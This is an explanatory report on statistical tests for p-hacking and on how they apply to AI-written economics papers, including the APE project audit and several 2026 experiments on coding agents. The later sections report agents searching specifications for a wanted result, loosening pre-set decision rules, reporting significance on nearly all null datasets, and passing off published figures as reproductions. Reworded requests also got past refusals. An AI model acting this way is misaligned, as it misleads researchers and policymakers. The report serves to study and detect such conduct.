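Uncertainty of this kind harms a caliper test because it does not move results equally in both directions. The printed ratio is one whole number divided by another, so when the significand is 1, it can only be 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on. When the significand is 2, the ratio can also be 1.5 or 2.5. Every significand can produce a ratio of exactly 2, which is just above the 1.96 threshold. For significands from 1 to 7, 2 is the only possible ratio between 1.86 and 2.06. Coarsely rounded results in a caliper of width 0.1 will therefore all fall on the significant side, whatever their true values.

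The stars that authors print beside their coefficients show how often a caliper test misleads by counting every ratio of exactly 2 as significant. Brodeur, Carrell and colleagues found 232 results with this ratio, 220 of which came with information from significance stars. Of these, 142 had two or three stars, which normally means significant at the 5 percent level or better. The other 78, more than a third, had one star or none, so their authors, who had the unrounded numbers, had reported them as not significant at that level.

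Rounding is more likely to cause a false positive in a large sample. In a simulation by Kranz and Pütz with no selection, rounding raised the average share of significant results within 0.2 of the threshold from 50 to 53.9 percent. With about 1,000 independent results in that window, a caliper test would reject an even split about 80 percent of the time because of rounding alone. According to Personal Learnings' *Scott's Mixtape*, a digest of Scott Cunningham's newsletter, Cunningham retracted his claim that AI agents p-hack, because the result was a rounding artefact.

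### What remains after correcting for rounding

One correction is to drop results that are rounded too coarsely. Kranz and Pütz drop those whose standard error has a significand below 37. This cutoff follows from the formula above. If the significand is 37 and the printed ratio is 2, the true ratio is at least (74 − 0.5)/(37 + 0.5) = 1.96, so it cannot be below the threshold.

Another correction, de-rounding, keeps every result and fills in the missing digits at random. For a coefficient of 0.02 and a standard error of 0.01, a computer draws one value between 0.015 and 0.025 and another between 0.005 and 0.015, then divides the first by the second. About 52 percent of such draws give a ratio above 1.96. Researchers can use a single draw for each result, or repeat the draws many times and take the median of the estimates.

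Kranz and Pütz tested both corrections on simulated literatures. The table shows the average estimated share of significant results within 0.2 of the threshold, and how often the 95 percent confidence interval contained the true share.

| Treatment of rounding | True share 50%: estimate (coverage) | True share 65%: estimate (coverage) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.9% (10%) | 67.5% (39%) |
| Drop significands below 37 | 50.0% (95%) | 64.9% (95%) |
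| De-round, one draw | 50.0% (95%) | 63.2% (67%) |
| De-round, median of 100 draws | 50.0% (97%) | 63.2% (69%) |

De-rounding works well when there is no bunching, but it smooths away some of the real bunching when there is. Dropping coarsely rounded results avoids this but leaves less data. In the *Methods Matter* sample, it widened the confidence intervals by 25 percent on average, about as much as losing a third of the observations would. It also removed more than half of the results with z-statistics of 5 or more, because large z-statistics tend to have small standard errors with few printed digits. This matters little for a narrow caliper, but it changes the sample for a bunching estimator fitted to the upper tail.

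In their published comment on *Methods Matter*, Kranz and Pütz (2022) applied their correction to the original data. The evidence for bunching at the 5 percent threshold disappeared for difference-in-differences but remained for instrumental variables. Difference-in-differences had the most results with a ratio of exactly 2, so the correction affected it most.

In their reply, Brodeur and colleagues accepted the change and called this their "shakiest finding". They noted that the bunching for difference-in-differences is now larger at the 10 percent threshold. They also looked at results reported as p-values, t-statistics or confidence intervals, which avoid the division problem. The reply's appendix shows a similar overall distribution for these results, with a larger spike just above the 10 percent threshold. But the subsample is small, and authors who report t-statistics may differ from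 those who don't.

The evidence at the 10 percent threshold is less solid than the reply suggests. After the correction, 58.5 percent of the difference-in-differences results within 0.2 of 1.65 are above it, which is very unlikely under an even split. But honestly reported results from studies with 80 percent power would give about 56 percent, because their density is still rising there. The share also falls as the window narrows, to 56.9 percent at a width of 0.1 and 51.2 percent at 0.05, as it would if the density were rising smoothly. The narrowest window has only 80 results, too few to rule out a real jump. For instrumental variables, the share stays between 57 and 62 percent at every width, which is harder to explain without selection.

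Correcting for rounding also weakens the evidence of p-hacking in journal submissions. Brodeur, Carrell and colleagues then found virtually no evidence of it with the tests developed by Elliott and colleagues, except with the one that uses curvature and bounds. One of their two corrections was de-rounding, which can remove real bunching, so the weaker results do not show that the original finding was false. In the histogram, the pile-up at the 10 percent threshold became slightly larger and the one at 5 percent became slightly smaller.

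The second part of the comment on *Methods Matter* concerns the estimate that 16 percent of insignificant instrumental-variable results are missing. That estimate assumes that selection does not change the share of published z-statistics above 5. But if 12 percent of all results are above 5, and a fifth of all results, none of them above 5, are unpublished, then the published share above 5 is 12/80, or 15 percent. A curve fitted to 15 percent rather than 12 is wrong even if its general shape is correct.

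Kranz and Pütz tried fitting only the shape of the tail, which avoids this problem, but their estimates were unstable. For difference-in-differences, the estimated centre of the curve ranged from −5.6 to 5.8 depending on which very large z-statistics they included. The directly counted shares of results just above and below the thresholds are a safer baseline for comparison with AI-written papers than any estimate of how many results are missing.

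### How rarely null results reach print

Another way to compare literatures is by how often their papers report null results. Briggs, Mellon and Arel-Bundock (2026), in *It must be very hard to publish null results*, measured this in political science. They used a language model, GPT-5 mini, to read 101,475 articles published since 2010 in 156 journals, after checking that it extracted information more reliably than trained graduate students. Of these articles, 39,820 used statistical tests.

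Among the statistical articles, 94 percent report at least one non-null result in the abstract and 18 percent report at least one null result. Just 1.7 percent report only null results, a share that hardly changed between 2010 and 2024. The share is 2.3 percent in the top three journals, 3.1 percent for experiments and 6.3 percent for preregistered studies. Preregistration might make authors more willing to report nulls, or authors who preregister might already have been more willing.

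Briggs and colleagues then ask how many nulls there should be. They assume that 75 percent of tested hypotheses are true and that studies have 25 percent power, which they take from an estimate for the whole discipline. The chance that a single test comes out null is then

1 − 0.75 × 0.25 − 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.80.

If a study runs five independent tests, each with an 80 percent chance of a null result, all five are null with probability 0.80^5, or about 33 percent. To match the observed rate of 1.7 percent, a study with only null results must have less than a 4 percent chance of being published with any of them in its abstract. Under a range of assumptions, significant results are an estimated 10 to 100 times as likely as null results to enter the published record.

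This estimate depends heavily on low power. If power were 80 percent, only 0.9 percent of studies with five tests would find no significant results, and the 1.7 percent rate would require no selection against such studies. Papers would still be reporting their results selectively, because about 90 percent of studies would have both significant and null results, while only 16 percent of abstracts mention both. Studies by human political scientists probably do have low power, but those by an agent with a large administrative dataset may not, so the agent could produce very few null papers without hiding any.

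The share of null results also depends on whether one counts individual results or abstracts. More than half of the individual results in *Methods Matter* are insignificant at the 5 percent level, whereas fewer than 2 percent of the political science abstracts contain only nulls. The disciplines differ, but both figures could hold within one discipline, because an article with 24 main results can have 12 insignificant ones and still have a significant one to report in its abstract.

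### Choosing a comparison group for AI-written papers

An auditor who compares AI papers with published economics as a whole can mistake a difference in method for an effect of AI authorship. Within 10 percent of the threshold, published economics splits 52 to 48 between significant and insignificant results, but human difference-in-differences papers have 125 significant results for every 100 insignificant ones, or 56 to 44. If every paper on an AI platform used difference-in-differences and the results also split 56 to 44, they would look worse than economics as a whole only because of the choice of method. The auditor can avoid this mistake by comparing papers within each method, or by including the method in a caliper regression alongside AI authorship.

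The human and AI samples must also contain the same type of test. People selected the main results in the human datasets by hand, so a program that pulls every coefficient from the AI papers would add controls, placebo tests and robustness checks to the AI sample only. The auditor should apply one set of written rules to both groups, ideally without knowing which papers came from agents. Each paper should count equally. Otherwise, a trial with 52 results would have almost three times the influence of an instrumental-variables paper with 18.

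Rounding can bias the comparison in either direction. An agent's regression output may be available at full precision, while the human results come from printed tables. Rounding would then inflate the human share of significant results by about 4 points, as in the simulation, and make the agent look more honest than it is. If the agent instead prints every table to two decimal places, even for outcomes with very small coefficients, rounding will inflate its own share. A fair comparison takes both sets of results from printed tables and drops coarsely rounded values by the same rule. If the AI results are also available at full precision, repeating the analysis with them will show how much the rounding mattered.

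Date is harder to match. The main economics sample comes from 2015 and 2018, and the AI-written papers come from 2026, after changes in estimators, data and journal rules. The human pattern was stable between 2005 and 2018, and in political science the rate of null-only abstracts stayed flat while the share of articles with replication files rose from about 10 to 50 percent. Both findings suggest that a few years make little difference. A newer human sample would match the AI papers' methods better, but some of its authors would have used agents, whereas people did the analysis in the older sample.

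Unpublished results are the hardest to match. If a platform releases every paper, journal articles are the wrong comparison, and even submitted manuscripts leave out studies that people abandoned. Brodeur, Carrell and colleagues cite a study by Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits that followed 221 survey experiments from the proposal onwards. Researchers were 60 percentage points more likely to write up strong results than null ones. An agent that must finish a paper whatever it finds cannot select in this way, so it should report more nulls than people do even if it p-hacks just as much.

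Registered reports come closer, because journals accept them before anyone knows the results. Briggs and colleagues cite a comparison in psychology in which 96 percent of standard articles had significant results, against 44 percent of registered reports. But registered reports also commit authors to an analysis in advance, which limits p-hacking as well as publication bias. They can serve as a benchmark for how often tests give significant results without p-hacking, but only for agents that study similar questions with similar statistical power.

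## Observation of AI-written papers: the audit of the APE project and its correction

Economists who test journals for p-hacking never see the studies that authors abandoned. The University of Zurich's APE project publishes its failures along with its finished papers, which removes much of that problem. In March 2026 the economist Scott Cunningham audited 651 APE papers, reported that the agents p-hack, and withdrew the claim three days later.

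### How APE produces a paper

The economist David Yanagizawa-Drott launched APE because nobody rigorously evaluates the vast majority of the world's policies, according to Big Muddy Blog's *An end to end AI pipeline for policy evaluation papers* (2026). Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) report in *Verifying the Verifiers* that the project generated its first 1,000 papers between January and April 2026. They did not know how good the papers were until they ran automated error scans later that year. Social Catalyst Lab warns readers not to base policy on the papers.

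Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, proposes research questions, downloads public data, writes and runs the analysis in R, and drafts the paper. Social Catalyst Lab uses eleven other models from seven companies to rank the ideas, review the drafts, audit the code and judge the results. If the data for a question are unavailable, the agent moves to another question. This selection happens before any estimate exists, so it can't favour significant results.

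The review stages come later and carry more risk, because models playing advisors and referees comment on a draft that already contains estimates, and the agent then revises it. A comment that the main effect looks imprecise could lead the agent to try another control group. Human referees tend to favour papers with marginally significant results, and a model that imitates them could have the same bias.

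SourcePulse's *ape-papers* describes a public repository that holds the text, R code and data for each APE paper. The agent also saves a research plan there before the analysis, and the version-control program git records the time. If the planned outcome is employment but the paper's main outcome is hours worked, an auditor can see the switch. A plan to study only "labour market outcomes" would rule out very little, and the timestamp cannot show whether the agent had already explored the data.

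Outsiders can rerun the analysis in a paper, but they cannot rerun the agent to see whether it would choose the same analysis again, because the repository leaves out the agent's code and the tournament system.

According to Zampa, APE releases all its outputs, including intermediate versions and failures. An auditor still has to decide which to count. Successive drafts of one study use the same data and largely the same regressions, so counting each one as a separate paper would exaggerate the evidence.

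### Does APE reward significant results?

After review, the papers compete in a tournament against one another and against articles from leading economics journals. A language model compares two papers at a time without knowing which one an AI wrote, and the system swaps their order in case the judge favours one position. Big Muddy Blog identifies the judge in February 2026 as Google's Gemini 3 Flash. APE later used Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, again avoiding a judge from the company whose model writes the papers.

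According to Zampa, the judge is instructed to reward questions that challenge conventional wisdom, candour about limitations, and credible research designs even when the results are null. It is also instructed to penalise weak designs, failed placebo tests and missing robustness checks. Papers that fail checks for fabricated data or replicability receive extra losses in the tournament. None of these rules makes release or ranking depend on a significant main result.

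The judge could still prefer significant findings, whatever its instructions. An auditor could test this by showing it two versions of a paper that differ only in whether the main estimate is significant. Comparing the tournament scores of null and significant papers with similar designs could also help.

Using those scores, Zampa found that among 981 AI-written papers, the ones whose abstracts resembled a lot of existing economics research scored higher, while the 41 human papers showed no such pattern. An audit restricted to APE's top-ranked papers would therefore overrepresent familiar topics. The human papers averaged 1,743 on the Elo scale, a rating system borrowed from chess, and the AI papers averaged 1,263. This 480-point gap implies that an average AI paper would beat an average human paper in about 6 percent of comparisons.

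The penalty for failed placebo tests gives the agent a reason to search for insignificant results, which can hide ordinary p-hacking from an audit that pools every coefficient. For example, if 60 main results fall just above the significance threshold and 40 fall just below it, adding 20 placebo results that the agent has pushed just below the threshold makes the pooled split 60 to 60, which shows no sign of p-hacking.

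### The spike at 2

Cunningham's stated goal, in the opening paragraph that Digital Humanities Now reprints, was to learn how AI agents think people present the findings of programme evaluations. Testing for p-hacking was not his main aim. He used Claude Code to collect the 651 papers and sent them to OpenAI, where a model that Personal Learnings identifies as GPT-4o classified each paper's research design, estimator, tables and figures.

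In the post of 27 March, Cunningham also reported p-hacking. He divided coefficients by standard errors to get t-statistics, which are nearly the same as z-statistics in large samples, and found a spike at 2. His bunching ratio was 1.52, meaning there were about 50% more results just above the threshold than expected.

A reader's question made him look again. Many of the t-statistics were exactly 2, because he had divided one rounded number by another. On 30 March he published a retraction titled "I Was Wrong About P-Hacking". When he dropped the exact 2s, the ratio fell to 1.02.

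Three days later, he explained the artefact in a third post with an interactive app. A true t-statistic does not depend on the units of the outcome, but a t-statistic reconstructed from a rounded table does. Suppose a policy raises the share of people in work by 0.0213, with a standard error of 0.0112. The true ratio is 1.90, which is not significant. A table with two decimal places shows 0.02 and 0.01, which give a ratio of 2. If the agent had measured the same outcome in percentage points, the table would show 2.13 and 1.12, and the ratio would still be 1.90.

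An agent that habitually expresses outcomes as shares would add false 2s to many papers. Kranz and Pütz had already shown that rounding accounted for the bunching at the 5 percent threshold in human difference-in-differences papers, so Cunningham's first result reflected a known kind of error.

If the comparison count stayed the same, the fall in the ratio from 1.52 to 1.02 means that exact 2s made up about a third of the results just above the threshold.

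### How much the corrected ratio rules out

Dropping the exact 2s removes the artefact, but it also removes real results, all from the significant side. Suppose 100 results were just below the threshold and 152 just above, including 50 exact 2s. Dropping those 50 leaves 100 below and 102 above, but some of the 50 were surely significant before rounding and some were not.

Human papers offer a rough guide. Of the results with a ratio of exactly 2 in submissions to the *Journal of Human Resources*, about 65 percent had stars marking them as significant at the 5 percent level. If the same were true of the agents' exact 2s, and their true values were all near the threshold, there would be about 134 results above it and 118 below, a ratio of about 1.1. That is a small excess, though larger than a ratio of 1.02 implies. The tables alone are not enough to determine which ratio is closer to the truth.

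The deletion weakens a bunching test most in the cases the test normally detects best. If an agent nudged a t-statistic from 1.90 to 1.97 and then reported it in a coarsely rounded table, the deletion would remove that result along with the artefacts.

This matters because APE's papers use observational data, where Data Colada suspects that slow p-hacking is more common than in experiments. If agents follow that pattern, many p-hacked results would land just past 1.96, and the correction would delete the coarsely rounded ones. Fast p-hacking would leave fewer results there to delete, but neither the original nor the corrected ratio would be likely to detect it.

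Sampling error adds to the uncertainty. If 5 percent of results fall within 0.1 of the threshold, a sample of one headline result from each of the 651 papers would include only about 33 in that range. A caliper test on 33 results has roughly a one-in-four chance of detecting a 60–40 split.

Using every coefficient gives a larger sample, but coefficients from the same paper may be correlated. If the window held 1,500 results, in groups of four from the same paper with a correlation of 0.5 within each group, they would carry about as much information as 600 independent results. If the ratio is the count above the threshold divided by the count below, the 95 percent confidence interval around 1.02 would then run from about 0.87 to 1.20. That would exclude the ratios above 2 found in older political science and sociology samples, but not a modest 54–46 split.

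The interval could be much wider still, because the same agent wrote all the papers and its habits may make the results correlated. If every pair of the 1,500 results had a correlation of only 0.01, together they would provide as much information as about 94 independent results. For conclusions about AI agents in general, the interval would then run from 0.68 to 1.54, which includes the ratio that Cunningham first took as evidence of p-hacking.

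The language model that reads the papers can also make mistakes. Random mistakes have little effect. If a tenth of the extracted results were wrong and fell evenly on both sides of the significance threshold, a 60–40 split would look like 59–41. The distortion is larger when the model misses one kind of result more often than the other. If it found every significant result but missed a fifth of the insignificant ones, perhaps because the text discusses them less, an even split would look like 1.25 significant results for every insignificant one.

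Models can also round numbers themselves. In an earlier project, Cunningham asked the smaller model GPT-4o-mini to score political speeches on a scale from −100 to +100. Personal Learnings reports that all 285,376 scores were one of nine multiples of 25. Copying a number from a table is easier than scoring a speech, and the model may do it accurately. But an auditor looking for a pile-up at a round number should check a sample of the extracted values by hand.

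The corrected ratio therefore removes the evidence for p-hacking in these papers and makes very heavy bunching less likely, but it is far from proof that the agents did not search across specifications. Cunningham later found specification search in an experiment with minimum-wage data, where he could see the analyses the agents had abandoned.

### Mostly difference-in-differences

APE's agents rely heavily on difference-in-differences, which was used in 64 percent of the papers in a count of 592 and 74 percent in a count of 912. In the human sample from 25 economics journals, only about 27 percent of the test statistics came from difference-in-differences, and a larger share came from randomised trials.

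The pooled journal figure is therefore the wrong baseline. If 74 percent of APE's results matched the human difference-in-differences ratio of 1.25 and the rest matched the ratio of 1.10 for economics as a whole, the combined ratio would be about 1.2, even if the agents behaved exactly like human authors.

Both human figures were calculated before the correction for rounding, so comparing the human 1.25 with the agents' corrected 1.02 does not show that agents are more honest than economists. The uncorrected figures are 1.52 for agents and 1.25 for humans, which makes the agents look worse, but the difference could come from coarser tables or from the way Cunningham calculated his ratio. The fairest comparison available is between the corrected results, which do not show a difference between the two groups because neither has clear bunching at the 5 percent threshold.

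Even a baseline limited to difference-in-differences is imperfect, because the method has changed. Personal Learnings notes that the agents mostly used two versions. The older version, two-way fixed effects, is a single regression that accounts for permanent differences between places and for shocks that hit every place in the same year. The Callaway–Sant'Anna estimator, which is newer than the human sample, compares each group of places that adopted a policy at the same time with places not yet affected, then averages the results.

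The two versions can give different estimates and standard errors from the same data, so even without p-hacking, agents in 2026 might produce a different distribution of t-statistics than economists did in 2015. An agent could also p-hack by running both versions and reporting only the one that gave a significant result. It could defend either choice, since economists have published many papers with each.

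Splitting the sample by method also leaves little data on the less common methods. Of 912 papers, about 675 would use difference-in-differences and 237 would use something else. At one headline result per paper, only about 12 results from the second group would fall within 0.1 of the threshold. An auditor would need many more instrumental-variables papers from APE, for example, to say anything useful about p-hacking in them.

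### A better audit from the public code

Most human literatures don't offer a way to avoid the rounding problem, but APE's repository does. An auditor can rerun the R code and save each coefficient and standard error unrounded. Each result then falls on the correct side of the threshold, so the auditor doesn't need to delete the exact 2s or guess their missing digits.

An auditor could use the time-stamped research plan to decide which result to count, by finding the estimate in the code's output that matches the outcome and estimator named in the plan. Ideally, whoever does the matching would not see whether the estimate was significant. Papers whose headline result differs from the planned one should be counted separately, because a concentration of barely significant results among them would be much more suspicious than the same concentration among the other papers.

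A rerun should use the same software versions as the original. When Cunningham had Claude Code run the Callaway–Sant'Anna estimator in six packages with the same data and settings, the estimates ranged from 0.0 to 2.38. The packages handled control variables differently. An auditor who updated a package could therefore change an estimate by more than any plausible p-hacking would, and then test results that the agent never saw.

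With unrounded headline results, the auditor could repeat the caliper test at 1.96 and at 1.65, the 10 percent threshold, where the human difference-in-differences papers still show a possible excess. Tests based on the shape of the whole p-curve would also be worth running. Z-curve would help less, because with a few hundred significant results it could detect only a large gap between how often the agent should have found significance and how often it reported it.

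Full precision would show how many of the results printed as exactly 2 were significant, which is the question that caused the retraction. It would not recover regressions that the agent ran and then deleted from its code.

### Finance papers with the selection done in advance

Such an audit can miss selection entirely, as a set of AI-written finance papers shows. For *AI-Powered (Finance) Scholarship* (2025), Robert Novy-Marx and Mihail Velikov searched accounting data for signals, company characteristics that might predict stock returns. They put more than 30,000 candidates through a standard series of tests. A language model then wrote four papers on each of the 95 signals that passed, 380 in all.

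At APE, the agent chooses the analysis, so an excess of barely significant results could reflect its behaviour. In the finance papers, the selection was finished before the model began writing, so a caliper test would instead reflect the screening rule that two human economists chose and disclosed.

The test of the finished papers might find nothing even if the signals were worthless. Suppose all 30,000 candidates were independent noise and the researchers kept the 95 with the largest absolute z-statistics. All 95 would be above about 2.95 in absolute value, leaving the window around 1.96 empty. Novy-Marx and Velikov used a more demanding procedure, and this calculation is no reason to think that their signals are noise.

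The 380 papers also provide fewer than 380 separate pieces of evidence. The model gave the same signal different names and theoretical explanations, so four introductions could each present a separate hypothesis for one set of results. Someone who sampled the papers without knowing this would count each signal up to four times, and might mistake the agreement between the four papers for replication.

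Readers most need to know the number of candidates. To keep the chance of even one false positive below 5 percent, a simple correction requires a z-statistic of about 3.5 for 95 tests and about 4.8 for 30,000. A signal with a z-statistic of 4 meets only the first threshold, and the 380 papers would look the same whether there were 95 tests or 30,000.

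## Controlled experiments: when agents search for a wanted result

Cunningham's audit could not show how APE's agents would have behaved under different instructions. A researcher can test this in an experiment by fixing the data and the question, giving many copies of an agent different instructions, and comparing what they report. In the 2026 experiments, the instructions ranged from a plain research question to an explicit request for misconduct. The kind of search an instruction prompts determines whether a test of the published results could later detect that search.

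### No pressure at all

Gao and Xiao (2026), in *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents*, gave 150 Claude Code agents the same six hypotheses about how trading in a large American index fund changed between 2015 and 2024. A hundred agents ran on Sonnet 4.6 and fifty on the larger Opus 4.6. The agents could not see one another's work, and nobody asked them for a significant result.

The agents still disagreed about how daily trading volume had changed. Ninety of them measured volume in dollars and found growth of about 6 percent a year, while the other 60 counted shares and found a fall of nearly 5 percent. They agreed much more closely on the quoted bid-ask spread, which the instructions defined. All 150 found that it had narrowed, and the middle half of their estimates spanned only 0.43 percentage points, compared with 10.7 points for volume. The two models also differed in how they measured market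 efficiency. Every Opus agent used a variance ratio, while 87 percent of the Sonnet agents used autocorrelation.

The design copies a project in which 164 human teams tested hypotheses about European stock-index futures. The middle half of the human estimates covered a range about as wide as the standard error of a single estimate. Because the two projects used different data, comparing them can't show whether agents or people disagree more, but the disagreements had different causes. Every agent fitted a straight-line trend, and none used the period-to-period relative changes that caused much of the spread in the human estimates.

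Feedback also affected the human teams and the agents differently. The human teams' spread fell by 47 percent over four stages. Written reviews from other AI models did not change the agents' spread, but when Gao and Xiao showed the agents the five highest-rated papers, it fell by 80 to 99 percent among agents using the same kind of measure. Many agents copied the top papers' methods; of 87 that had used autocorrelation, 62 switched to the variance ratio they saw in those papers. The spread grew on two of the six hypotheses because only some agents adopted the new methods.

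These are nonstandard errors, the honest variation between analysts, and they leave no pile-up at 1.96. Suppose no effects exist, but each agent's choice of measures shifts its estimate by a random amount about as large as the standard error. The variance of the z-statistics doubles, and 17 percent of the results are significant instead of 5 percent. The distribution stays smooth, and 48 percent of results within 0.1 of the threshold are significant, so a caliper test would not detect a problem. P-curve analysis would produce a right-skewed curve, which would be read as evidential value even though the extra significant results come only from the agents' choice of measures.

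### A belief or a reading list

A mild way to push an agent toward a result is to tell it what its user believes. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) did this with agents testing whether immigration reduces public support for the welfare state. They used survey data that 42 human teams with a stated view on immigration had already analysed. Twenty agents received a short paragraph expressing a pro-immigration view, twenty received an anti-immigration one, and all were told to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent fitted 100 models in ten rounds and then chose one to report.

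The two groups reached opposite conclusions on average, and the gap between them was 72 percent as large as the gap between human researchers on the two sides. A gap remained after Miao and colleagues shuffled the data to remove any link between immigration and attitudes. The groups' estimates were nearly identical in the first round but drifted apart as the agents used earlier results to decide what to try next. The final choice widened the gap further. When an anti-immigration agent and a pro-immigration agent got almost the same negative estimate, the first took it as evidence, while the second attributed it to differences between countries and added more controls.

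A caliper test would find little after this procedure. The agents had to fit all 100 models, so they could not stop at the first significant one, and choosing the result closest to the wanted answer gives no special weight to 1.96. The two groups' average z-statistics differed by 5.7 according to the paper's main text, though Gunsilius and colleagues read 4.2 from one of its figures. If a gap of 4.2 splits evenly around zero, each group's average is about 2.1 in absolute value. A plot that ignored signs would then have a smooth hump near the threshold, with no step at 1.96. A plot that kept the signs would be more informative, because one dataset should not strongly support both answers.

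These personas may not have the same effect on newer models. Gunsilius and colleagues reran the immigration experiment with the original prompts. Sonnet 4.6 behaved much as before, with 13 of its 18 anti-immigration agents reporting significant negative effects. With the newer Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, no agent reported a significant result that matched its persona.

Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (also titled *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?*), also found that a stated belief had little effect on the same immigration question. They told 20 runs each of Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, that the analyst believed immigration strongly reduces support for social policy. The agents changed many of their methods, but the average estimate hardly changed. The study used newer models than Miao and colleagues did and did not require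 ten rounds of exploration. Either difference could explain why the two studies disagree.

A reading list had a larger effect in *Claude Code 45* (Cunningham, 2026). Cunningham gave 300 agents the same American data and asked them to estimate the effect of the minimum wage on employment. All the agents read a summary of a guide to difference-in-differences, which included a warning about the older two-way fixed effects regression. A third also read a short literature summary naming four papers that found job losses, and another third read one naming four papers that found no effect.

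In the first wave of 150 agents, Cunningham allowed only the Callaway–Sant'Anna estimator, and the three groups' estimates were distributed similarly. In the second wave, he let the agents choose between that estimator, a similar new one and two-way fixed effects. The agents that had read about job losses chose two-way fixed effects about 24 percentage points more often than the others, despite the warning, and also reported more negative effects.

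The estimator mattered mainly because it limited which panels and minimum-wage measures an agent could use. Callaway–Sant'Anna needs an untreated comparison group, and a rise in the federal minimum wage can leave no state untreated, so an analysis has to fit between federal rises. Two-way fixed effects doesn't have this restriction, and it accepts the minimum wage in dollars, whereas the newer methods need a yes-or-no treatment. Among agents that had read about job losses, the average panel grew from 17.1 years in the first wave to 21.6 years for those using two-way fixed effects in the second. More than two-thirds of this group used a continuous measure of the minimum wage, and no agent in the other groups did. Cunningham ran both estimators on the same panels and got almost the same results.

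Only 3 of 49 estimates from the job-loss group were significant in the first wave, but almost half were in the second. Some of that rise may reflect the greater precision of a longer panel. Cunningham says this is not p-hacking, which is reasonable if p-hacking is defined strictly as selecting among results. He compares the agents' final choices, which could have shifted before any agent saw a result. An agent that ran one biased analysis and reported it faithfully would not have p-hacked under that definition.

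The same habit could still seriously distort a literature. Suppose it moved the z-statistics of a whole set of studies from around zero to around 1.96. Half of the results would become significant, and those close to the threshold would split evenly between the two sides. The p-curve would look like that of unbiased studies of a real effect with 50 percent power. None of the tests could distinguish the shared bias from a real effect, because both shift every estimate in the same way.

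### A request for a supporting result

Alizadeh and colleagues also tried a stronger instruction. They asked agents to explore defensible analyses and select the results closest to the hypothesis that immigration reduces support for social policy. Each agent completed 20 runs with this instruction and 20 without it.

| | Claude Code, neutral | Claude Code, asked for support | Codex, neutral | Codex, asked for support |
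|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs concluding that the hypothesis was supported | 2 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Estimates significant in the supporting direction | 18.7% | 26.0% | 23.4% | 24.7% |

Claude Code's conclusions reversed while its estimates barely changed, because it changed how it got from many estimates to one conclusion. Some of its neutral plans set a demanding rule in advance, such as requiring four of six outcomes to show a significant negative effect. Under the stronger instruction, fewer plans contained a rule, and the number of conclusions that quoted one fell from ten to two. Twelve runs under this instruction set no rule, and at least ten of them found support for the hypothesis, compared with two of the nine runs that set no rule without the instruction. Claude Code openly loosened a rule less often, in three runs.

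Claude Code produced 53 estimates on average in a neutral run. About 19 percent of them were significant and negative, so it typically had around ten it could cite in support of the hypothesis. Codex produced about 18 estimates per run and usually concluded that they did not support the hypothesis, whatever the instruction.

If the paper prints the same estimates and changes only its conclusion, the z-statistics and the result of every test in this report stay the same. A test on focal results could do slightly better, because the share of significant focal results rises when the agent moves one of its ten significant estimates into the abstract and the auditor counts that one. But there is no reason to expect the chosen estimates to lie just above 1.96. A more direct check is to compare the conclusion with the full results table, or with the rule in the plan if there is one.

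This result covers one question and is clear for only one of two agents. Alizadeh and colleagues also point out that nobody has given human researchers the same instruction and checked whether their conclusions changed more than their estimates did.

The pressure to confirm can also affect work that involves no choice of model. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026), agents tried to reproduce published findings, including some that could not be reproduced because data or code was missing. The correct answer in those cases was to say so. When the request implied that the findings should be confirmed, Claude Code's accuracy on these cases fell from 100 to 70 percent and Codex's from 90 to 60 percent. An agent that passes off a published number as its own reproduction adds a copy of an existing z-statistic to the literature. A caliper test would count the copy as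 an independent result, even though it reflects whatever selection produced the original.

Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, varied in finer steps how strongly the prompt steered the agent. They ran 4,946 analyses with four models on three datasets, which covered red cards in football, a trial of AI help for programmers, and American election surveys. Some prompts called the hypothesis plausible or implausible. Two others asked the agent to look for specifications that supported it, and the stronger of these encouraged exploration that amounts to p-hacking.

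Calling the hypothesis plausible or implausible made only a modest difference. The share of runs that found support for it was 34 to 66 percentage points higher under the strongest prompt than under the sceptical one, depending on the dataset. An AI auditor that read the full transcripts rejected 57 percent of the runs under the strongest prompt and 23 percent under the neutral one. If half the agents on a platform received the strongest prompt and half the neutral one, auditing would reduce the strongly prompted agents' share of papers from 50 percent to about 36 percent.

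Bertran and colleagues fixed the quantity that every agent had to estimate. An agent could change the control variables, the sample or the standard errors, but could not switch to an unrelated outcome. Successive attempts were therefore probably closely correlated, as in slow p-hacking. Slow p-hacking leaves a clear pile-up just below 0.05 only if the agent stops at its first significant result, and we cannot tell from the support rates whether these agents stopped there.

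Agents had far more freedom in the zero-effect simulations by Gunsilius and colleagues. The data described an imaginary employment programme with 2,000 participants and nine outcomes, each measured after 6 and 12 months. In the scenario, a team needed one compelling and defensible finding for its next study, and the agent was free to explore the data. Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant result 54 percent of the time, GPT-6.1-Sol 88 percent and GPT-6-Luna 98 percent.

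Testing each of the 18 outcomes once would produce at least one false positive at most 60 percent of the time. Opus could have reached its rate just by choosing an outcome, but Luna must also have varied something else, such as the sample or the regression. Gunsilius and colleagues took data from three published economics experiments and shuffled the treatment or invented one. Luna reported significance in 97 percent of these 102 datasets, almost the same rate as before.

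Luna was also one of the models that ignored its assigned persona on immigration. In another test, a researcher at a pro-immigration think tank asked it for the most compelling finding on immigration and welfare support. It ran the same regression for six outcomes and led with the clearest estimate, which was negative and unhelpful to the client (*p* = 0.012). It had selected for statistical strength rather than the client's opinion. Reporting the clearest of six results produces no particular concentration of *p*-values at 0.05, so a test that looks for one would miss this selection. An auditor looking for results that favour the client would miss it too.

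### Requests for misconduct

Asher and colleagues tested even stronger pressure from the user. They ran ten sessions for each combination of two coding agents, eight prompts and data from four published papers, 640 sessions in total. The agents refused open requests to p-hack. Some requests that presented the same search as an ordinary methodological task got past the refusals, as *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) also notes. Miao and colleagues summarise this experiment and the one by Bertran and colleagues as showing that explicit prompting inflates estimates, while neutral or directional wording moves them only modestly. The inflation was larger in observational studies than in randomised experiments.

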